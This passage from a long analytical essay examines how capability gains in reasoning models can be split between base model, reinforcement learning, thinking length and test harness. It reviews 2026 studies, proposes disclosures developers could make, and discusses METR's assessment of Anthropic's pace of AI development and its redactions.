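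The extra run took about 113,000 processor-hours, or about 11% of what Ai2 had used for pretraining, mid-training and the long documents. DeepSeek reports 147,000 hours for R1, including R1-Zero and the creation of the worked examples, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is about 5% of the $5.6 million that Ettinger and colleagues cite for V3. R1's own RL took only 41,000 of those hours, but it relied on examples from R1-Zero, whose training accounted for most of the rest.

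Some published scores aren't comparable even when a release is fully open. Ai2 reports 43.8% on MATH for the 32-billion-parameter base model and 96.2% for Olmo 3.1 Think, but it tests base models and finished models with different benchmarks and procedures, so part of the 52-point gap could come from the difference in testing. Because the weights are public, others can test both models under one procedure. Alibaba hasn't released the base model for Qwen 3 32B, so they can't do the same for that model, which scored 80.8% on AIME 2024 compared with 80.6% for Olmo 3.1 Think.

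Other models wrote some of Olmo's worked examples, so Olmo may have inherited some RL gains from those models, as Nemotron did from R1.

### Experiments that control every stage

Researchers can avoid inherited reasoning altogether by training small models from scratch on invented problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did this with models of 100 million parameters. The problems were arithmetic stories, such as counting the animals in several zoos, and the number of operations set the difficulty. They pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL to problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

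On problems as easy as those in pretraining, RL raised the success rate for a single attempt but not the share of problems solved within 128 attempts, so the models had become more reliable at problems they could already solve. On harder problems, RL also raised the share solved within 128 attempts, by up to 42%, provided the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which made them difficult for the base model but not out of reach. These results may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether RL adds ability. The studies that found no new ability mostly used mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining covers heavily, while those that found some used unusual tasks.

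The same researchers also varied the pretraining data while keeping the RL fixed. The pretraining text covered one kind of story at every level of difficulty, and included a second kind only in its simplest form, with two operations. RL failed to teach the model to solve harder stories of the second kind when that kind made up 0.1% of the text or less, but at 1% it succeeded even on stories with 20 operations. Someone who saw only the RL stage would conclude that the same RL training was useless in one model and very effective in the other.

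A third experiment divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL, both using problems with 11 to 14 operations. Each RL problem counted as about 20,000 tokens of ordinary training, because the model had to attempt it six times. On new problems of the same difficulty, spending a fifth of the compute on RL and the rest on mid-training gave the highest success rate for a single attempt. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, spending most of it on RL worked better. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on these problems. The relative value of the two stages therefore depended on the difficulty of the test problems.

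A model that scores well before RL doesn't necessarily gain much from it. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic in which symbols such as "e7" stand for numbers. In half the problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations. In the other half, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The first kind is easier to solve by working forwards, and the second by working backwards. One model learned only to work forwards, one only backwards, and one learned both but chose between them at random.

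All three models solved about 80% of the problems before RL. After the same RL on longer problems, the forward model levelled off at about 60% on those problems and the backward model at about 50%, while the model that could use both methods reached at least 95%. RL taught this last model which method to use for which problem and made it somewhat better at carrying out the methods, but no new method appeared. The large difference after RL came entirely from the earlier examples, but an outsider who treated the three models as equal because of their 80% scores would have credited it to better RL.

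### What RL changes inside a model

Several studies from 2026 started from existing base models and tried to reproduce the effect of RL by other means. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with RL, which raised its success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but used the RL model's token wherever the two models preferred different ones, at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's success rate to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL (95% interval 77% to 109%).

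The answers also differed in length, averaging 3,248 tokens for the base model, 6,504 for the RL model and 6,217 for the mixture. A few tokens from the RL model were enough to make the base model reason at greater length, and the base model still wrote most of that reasoning itself. The effect of RL is therefore hard to separate from the effect of longer thinking, even at the level of single tokens, because some of the token choices that RL changes also make the answer longer.

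Much of the effect came from the opening. The RL model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its score to 13.2% and produced about a third of the gain from RL. The later replacements added another 5.2 points, mainly because they came from the RL model. Inserting the base model's own preferred token at points of disagreement brought the score to only 14.7%.

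Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* that the most visible effect of a short RL run was better formatting. They graded answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a strict grader, which required the right answer inside a particular pair of tags, and a lenient one, which ignored the tags. RL raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% but changed the lenient score much less. The researchers then identified internal features that RL had strengthened and amplified them in the original model, without any RL. This raised its strict score to 19.2%. Overall, they estimate that amplifying such features recovers around 80% of the gain from RL.

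*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* covers nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Its method steers the base model towards particular kinds of reasoning step and uses a classifier to decide when each is needed. This closed about 76% of the gap between the two models when the reasoning model was trained with RL, but only 11% when it had learned from a stronger model's solutions. The paper concludes that RL mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while learning from another model's solutions adds new ones. If so, reasoning text in pretraining could raise the base model's score and also supply abilities for later RL to draw on, as the examples of working backwards did for Krishnamurthy and colleagues.

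Nearly all of a gain can depend on RL even if the base model already had every necessary skill, so these results are not evidence that RL deserves little credit. The 4% of tokens that made the difference in Qwen3-4B came from an RL-trained model, and Du and colleagues needed the RL checkpoints to find out which features to amplify.

RL should get less credit only where an ordinary change to the test would have produced the same improvement. A base model that loses points for missing tags needs a better prompt or a more lenient grader, and a comparison without either will overstate the gain from RL. Adding the word "Alright" to the prompt is a borderline case, since anyone can do it but the researchers chose the word because the RL model used it.

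### How far the results transfer to frontier models

Most of these experiments used far smaller models and much less RL than commercial developers do. DeepSeek's run is included here for comparison.

| Experiment | Parameters | RL tasks | Length of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Neubig and Yue | 0.1 billion | invented arithmetic stories | 200,000 samples |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | 1.5 billion | arithmetic with symbols | 500–1,000 steps |
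| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | 4 billion | competition mathematics | 460 steps |
| R1-Zero | 671 billion | mathematics, code and logic | 10,400 steps |

The steps are not the same size in each experiment, so the last column gives only a rough idea of the difference.

Whether RL works can depend on the size of the model. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. These models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. But Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, also improved, so the base model's training data must matter as well as its size. The failure of RL in a small general model is therefore weak evidence that it would fail in a large one.

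Short runs also give a distorted picture of what RL does, because they mostly show changes in formatting. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 more steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a real but modest improvement in reasoning. That improvement came slowly, while about 86% of the change in the features they tracked had happened in the first 50 steps. Frontier developers train for much longer, so formatting probably accounts for a far smaller share of their gains.

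Nearly all these studies are also limited to mathematics problems with a single correct answer. Base models are trained on a lot of mathematics, and this is where RL is most likely to strengthen existing abilities rather than add new ones. Commercial developers also apply RL to long tasks that use tools, and pretraining text contains fewer complete examples of these. The results of Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that RL has more room to add ability on such tasks, as long as the model succeeds often enough to learn. Nobody has run an equally controlled experiment on them at the scale of a commercial model.

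For these reasons, figures such as 76%, 80% and 90.5% should not be applied to o3 or GPT-6 Astra. They describe how well a particular intervention imitated RL in particular models. Even the token-replacement method, which gave fairly stable results, recovered 87% to 107% of the gain on MATH-500, depending on the model.

The finding that gains from RL depend on the base model is much more likely to carry over. This dependence appeared in models trained from scratch, in fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion parameters, and in DeepSeek's attempts with networks of different sizes. If it also holds at the frontier, the same RL programme could add many points to one company's base model and few to another's. Ivanov's regression has no term that could represent this difference.

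## What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can study R1 and Olmo 3 one training stage at a time because anyone can download the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are unlikely to release the weights of their best models, but they could make much of the same analysis possible by publishing measurements. These would need to include a figure for each unknown in the formula S = f(B, R, T, H, C), for both the old model and the new.

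### A measurement for each unknown

| Disclosure | What it pins down | Work for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two releases share a base model, and the loss before and after mid-training | Base model | Publish existing figures |
| RL compute, divided by kind of task | Amount and content of RL training | Count both models the same way |
| Scores at checkpoints during RL | Gain during the RL stage | Test saved checkpoints |
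| Mean thinking tokens and compute per task | Thinking length | Read them from test logs |
| Scores of both models in one harness, on the same questions | Harness and test conditions | Run new tests |
| Score of the old base with the new RL | How far the gain from RL depends on the base | Train another model |

Developers could settle some cases with one sentence naming the base model. OpenAI, for example, could state whether it built o3 on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or something else, which outsiders have had to guess from knowledge cutoffs and prices. If two releases share a base, the base can't explain any of the gain between them.

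A figure for RL compute is more useful when the developer breaks it down by type of task. Suppose a developer doubled the RL on programming and left the RL on mathematics unchanged, and the new model gained 15 points on programming tests and 5 on mathematics tests. If the other changes helped both subjects equally, the extra RL added about 10 points in programming. That estimate is too low if the RL on programming also helped in mathematics, and too high if a better base model helped mainly with code.

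Developers would have to disclose mean compute per task, which includes work that a token count leaves out, such as extra attempts at an answer or repeated passes through the network. Customers can often get the token count from their bills, but only the developer knows the compute.

### Eight scores for one generation

Harness and thinking length are the easiest factors to separate, because a tester can change them without training anything. The tester can score every combination of old or new model, old or new harness, and low or high thinking budget. The eight scores here are invented.

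| | Low budget, old harness | Low budget, new harness | High budget, old harness | High budget, new harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 40 | 43 | 46 | 50 |
| New weights | 48 | 54 | 60 | 72 |

The old release scores 40 with the old harness and the low budget, and the new release scores 72 with the new harness and the high budget. A developer would normally publish only these two scores, a gain of 32 points.

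The other scores show how many points depend on each change. With the old weights, the new product would score 50, a loss of 22 points. It would lose 12 points with the old harness and 18 with the low budget. These losses add up to 52 points, far more than the gain, because some points depend on two or three of the changes together and are counted in more than one loss.

Starting from the old product, the new weights alone add 8 points, the new harness alone adds 3 and the higher budget alone adds 6, for a total of 17. The other 15 points come from interactions. In the old harness, the new weights and the higher budget together add 20 points, 6 more than the sum of their separate gains. Pairing the new weights with the new harness adds an extra 3 points, and pairing the new harness with the higher budget adds an extra 1. The last 5 points appear only when all three change.

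Written as an equation, with W, H and T equal to 0 for the old or low setting and 1 for the new or high one, the score is

S = k₀ + k₁W + k₂H + k₃T + k₄WH + k₅WT + k₆HT + k₇WHT.

Eight scores are enough to solve for the eight coefficients. The coefficient k₅ measures how much more the new weights gain from a higher budget than the old ones do, so it would help test METR's hypothesis, reported by Techkoll, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

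The interactions are harder to measure than the losses. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.5 × √2, or about 2 points, so a loss of 22 points is unmistakable. The three-way interaction combines all eight scores and has a standard error of 1.5 × √8, or about 4 points. The 5 points in the example could easily be chance, and ruling that out would take nearly three times as much testing. A tester who only wants to know what the gain depends on can skip the interactions and three of the tests, since the losses come from comparing 72 with 50, 60 and 54.

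Outsiders could run this experiment on many commercial models. ARC Prize has already run GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and at several thinking settings, which covers the new model's half of the comparison. The old model's half is incomplete because ARC Prize lists no run of GPT-5.6 Sol with the Provider Adapter. Developers could help by keeping old models and their harnesses available after a new release, and by letting testers set a thinking budget in tokens.

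### Dividing the gain from new weights

The eight scores cannot show how much of the 22-point gain from the new weights came from the base model and how much came from RL. They come from only two networks, one with the old base and old RL and the other with the new base and new RL, so base and RL change together in every comparison. Testing these networks with more harnesses or budgets would not help.

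Scores from different stages of training would help. The next table continues the example, with the new harness and the high budget throughout.

| | Before RL | After the old RL | After the new RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base | 30 | 50 | 61 |
| New base | 35 | 57 | 72 |

The developer trained both models, so it can get four of these scores by testing checkpoints. RL raised the old base from 30 to 50, a gain of 20 points, and the new base from 35 to 72, a gain of 37. A natural conclusion is that the better base contributed 5 of the 22 points between the final models and the better RL contributed 17.

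The remaining two scores show why this is misleading. Getting them requires crossed training runs, in which the developer applies one generation's RL to the other generation's base. The old base with the new RL scores 61, and the new base with the old RL scores 57, compared with 72 when both are new. Keeping the old base would therefore have lost 11 points rather than 5, and keeping the old RL would have lost 15. The new base was only 5 points ahead before RL, but its lead grew to 7 points with the old RL and 11 with the new, because RL improved it more than it improved the old base.

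A developer that can do only one crossed run has to choose whether to test the new base or the new RL. Applying the new RL to the old base shows what would have been lost without the new base. Applying the old RL to the new base shows the same for the new RL, and it supplies the counterfactual that was missing at the start, f(B₁, R₀, T₁, H₁, C₁).

Checkpoints from the middle of RL offer an approximation that takes less compute. If the new RL run used five times as much compute as the old one, a checkpoint from a fifth of the way through shows roughly what the new base achieves with the old amount of RL. That checkpoint has still benefited from the new tasks and method, so comparing it with the finished model isolates only the effect of training for longer. Scores from before RL should come from a lenient grader, so that badly formatted answers don't make the base model look weaker than it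 is.

A crossed run costs about as much as the RL stage it repeats. DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 cost about $294,000, but a run a hundred times as large would cost almost $30 million and take up processors that the developer wants for its next model. A crossed run on smaller versions of both models would cost less and could show whether the base and the RL reinforce each other, though the size of the effect might differ in the full models.

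### What developers publish now

The loss curves from November and December 2026 provide part of one item on the list, the base-model loss. Kaplan writes that AI companies rarely share this kind of data, and both companies published it to inform a debate about slowing AI development rather than to explain gains between models.

A loss curve without compute figures doesn't show why pretraining improved, and METR's Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help to interpret OpenAI's curve. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the sudden improvement. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. OpenAI could then have combined the improvements accumulated over that time with a large amount of unused compute.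 gw is not certain of this explanation, but considers it the one to accept unless a better one is found.

Disclosing each model's pretraining compute would help to separate gains due to scale from gains due to better methods and data. If the loss fell by 0.05 while compute rose tenfold, and small controlled runs showed that a tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.03, better methods and data would account for the other 0.02. Developers would also have to say when they adopted each method, to show whether the methods had built up over two years or arrived all at once.

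Outsiders have also tried to work out which of Anthropic's models share a base. METR's assessment of the company includes a chart of AECI scores with several unnamed internal models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of them have the same dates as public models and inferred that each is a different checkpoint of the same pretrained network as its public counterpart. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. If dprkay is right, these pairs provide two valuable comparisons with a fixed base. Matching dates are weak evidence, but Anthropic could easily confirm or deny that each pair shares a base.

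Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three measurements that every leading developer could report: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. The best-known result is that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This share of the work can't be read as a share of the resulting gains, because some research matters far more than the rest.

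Compute allocation is the most relevant of the three for attribution. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. But allocation helps only if the categories match the stages of training and the company also discloses the total. Suppose RL's share of training compute rises from 10% to 20%. RL compute has doubled if the total stayed the same, but grown sixfold if the total tripled.

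Anthropic's earlier report on AI that helps to improve itself was less informative about causes. On an internal test of making training code faster, its models' speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that the report does not separate the gains due to AI itself from those due to compute, data and human research.

### What the law requires

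European law comes closest to requiring developers to disclose a compute figure. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which face additional duties (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to record their training compute and main design choices. They must give this documentation on request to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities, which must keep it confidential. The code of practice that accompanies the Act provides a standard form for this information. The public receives a summary of the training data, but no compute figure.

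Even regulators may not learn much about attribution from the compute figure, because the amount that counts towards the threshold is a single total that includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL could account for 1% or 50% of a total of 10²⁶ operations. Regulators would need the total broken down by stage for successive models.

California's SB 53 requires less. Developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and RL, have to publish a report with each new frontier model. Those above a revenue threshold also have to publish a safety framework, but neither document has to state the training compute. Most Claude models of 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Kaplan, so the law probably doesn't require individual reports on them. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also concern frontier developers,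 and a guide listed in METR's *Notes* summarises them together with the Californian and European rules.

Ord adds that developers can use compute in ways that leave outsiders with less insight into their best models. A developer can let a model think for a long time about many problems, then train the next model on the results. Some reports suggest that OpenAI used o1 this way to produce training data for o3. Counting the compute used to produce that data toward o1, o3 or neither could greatly change the apparent growth of RL between them, so any legal definition would have to specify how to count it.

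Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score companies' openness out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases, and favours carefully designed transparency rules.

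### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic shows how much an outside group can establish from confidential access to a developer's data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. The data included metrics on pretraining and RL, the training compute in each domain, and benchmark scores for internal models, according to METR's description as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR therefore had several of the items an attribution would need.

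METR, though, wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and whether AI was the reason, not how much each stage of training contributed. AI assistance and training stages overlap as causes. If Claude agents wrote better RL tasks, the resulting gain came from both RL and AI assistance.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The AECI alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about, for example, how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

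The clearest finding about causes was METR's confident conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. A compute record can support this kind of conclusion well, because an input that grew at its usual rate can't explain a change of pace. But the finding does not rule out nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale RL a year after OpenAI, at least if it refers to total training compute. RL could have risen tenfold, from 2% to 20% of the total, without the total growing at all. Yearly figures for Anthropic's RL compute would test that suggestion much better.

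METR was less certain about what caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that AI help let people try many more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

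Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers also need compute for their experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which

progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵,

where labour includes work by AI. After allowing for growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This doesn't contradict METR's finding on training compute, because experiments use a separate budget.

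Under the formula, the credit each change gets also depends on the order in which the changes are counted, as it did for training and thinking length. Suppose labour and research compute both double, so that progress is twice as fast. The extra labour alone would make progress 2⁰·⁵⁵, or 1.46, times as fast, so labour gets 46% of the increase if it is counted first. The extra compute alone would make progress 1.37 times as fast, so labour gets the remaining 63% if it is counted second. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could also credit AI with the compute's share of the increase.

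Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would probably be the most useful for attribution, since they concern what changed apart from compute. METR also published no figures for individual stages of training.

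New tests could reduce the part of the remaining uncertainty that comes from test conditions, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Retesting the older Claude models in the current harness, as in the eight-score design, would show whether those scores were too low. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to run the unreleased models itself, so it could not run such an experiment on them.

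### Publishing without helping competitors

METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish defended them on the same grounds but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The concern is reasonable. In the invented example, a rival that learned the result of the crossed run would know that the new RL adds 11 points even to an old base, and could copy the general approach without running the experiments that showed it was worthwhile. Anthropic also wants the industry to slow down, and detailed disclosures could speed it up.

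The case for secrecy is strongest for detailed RL task categories and learning curves, because they show rivals where extra training helps most. It is weak for most other disclosures. Any customer can measure a released model's score in a common harness, so publishing it gives rivals almost nothing. Stating that two releases share a base model reveals little about how to build a better one.

Developers can protect sensitive figures by publishing ranges, but the ranges have to describe the change between models, not each model's total. If a developer reports that two successive models each used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations for RL, the amount could have risen or fallen by up to a factor of ten. Reporting that it rose three- to fivefold would be far more useful and would not reveal the size of either run. The same approach works for compute per task. If a developer published the compute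 and tokens used per task, a rival could divide one by the other to get the compute per token and estimate the size of the network from it. Publishing only the ratios between generations would keep that size hidden.

Confidential access lets evaluators examine the most sensitive data and can help them find problems in what a company publishes. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described AI's acceleration of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and included a higher figure as plausible, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. METR's earlier review of the February report (2026) found that Anthropic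 had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed with that report's conclusion about risk but thought the published evidence was inadequate to support it.

The terms of access affect how far readers can trust the result. Anthropic could veto publication of a short review in October 2026 and redact any part of it, though it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). In the longer assessment, METR controlled its conclusions and could disclose that redactions had taken place. But Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that its criticism of redactions could affect its future access to companies, so an evaluator in its position can't insist on an experiment that a company finds inconvenient.

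Anthropic has since widened its arrangements for outside evaluators. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR researchers will have access to internal systems comparable to that of employees, and that the company plans to host evaluators from several organisations. A conclusion about hidden data would be easier to trust if several evaluators reached it, especially if each analysed the data before seeing the others' results. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper first suggested.

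An evaluator could attribute gains without publishing the underlying data. It could choose the checkpoints and tests, oversee a crossed run, and report only rounded score losses, such as "10 to 15 points without the new base". The developer would have to agree to the design before seeing the scores, because otherwise it could withhold a comparison that made its new RL look unimpressive.

Delaying disclosure is the simplest way to avoid helping competitors, but it makes the figures less useful for decisions about current models. On METR's central estimate, after a one-year delay at Anthropic's present pace, the figures would be behind by about as much progress as two years brought at the earlier rate. Models that are already old need no further delay. OpenAI has replaced o3 several times, and so has Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so both companies could publish RL compute and checkpoint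 scores for these models now with little risk of helping a competitor.
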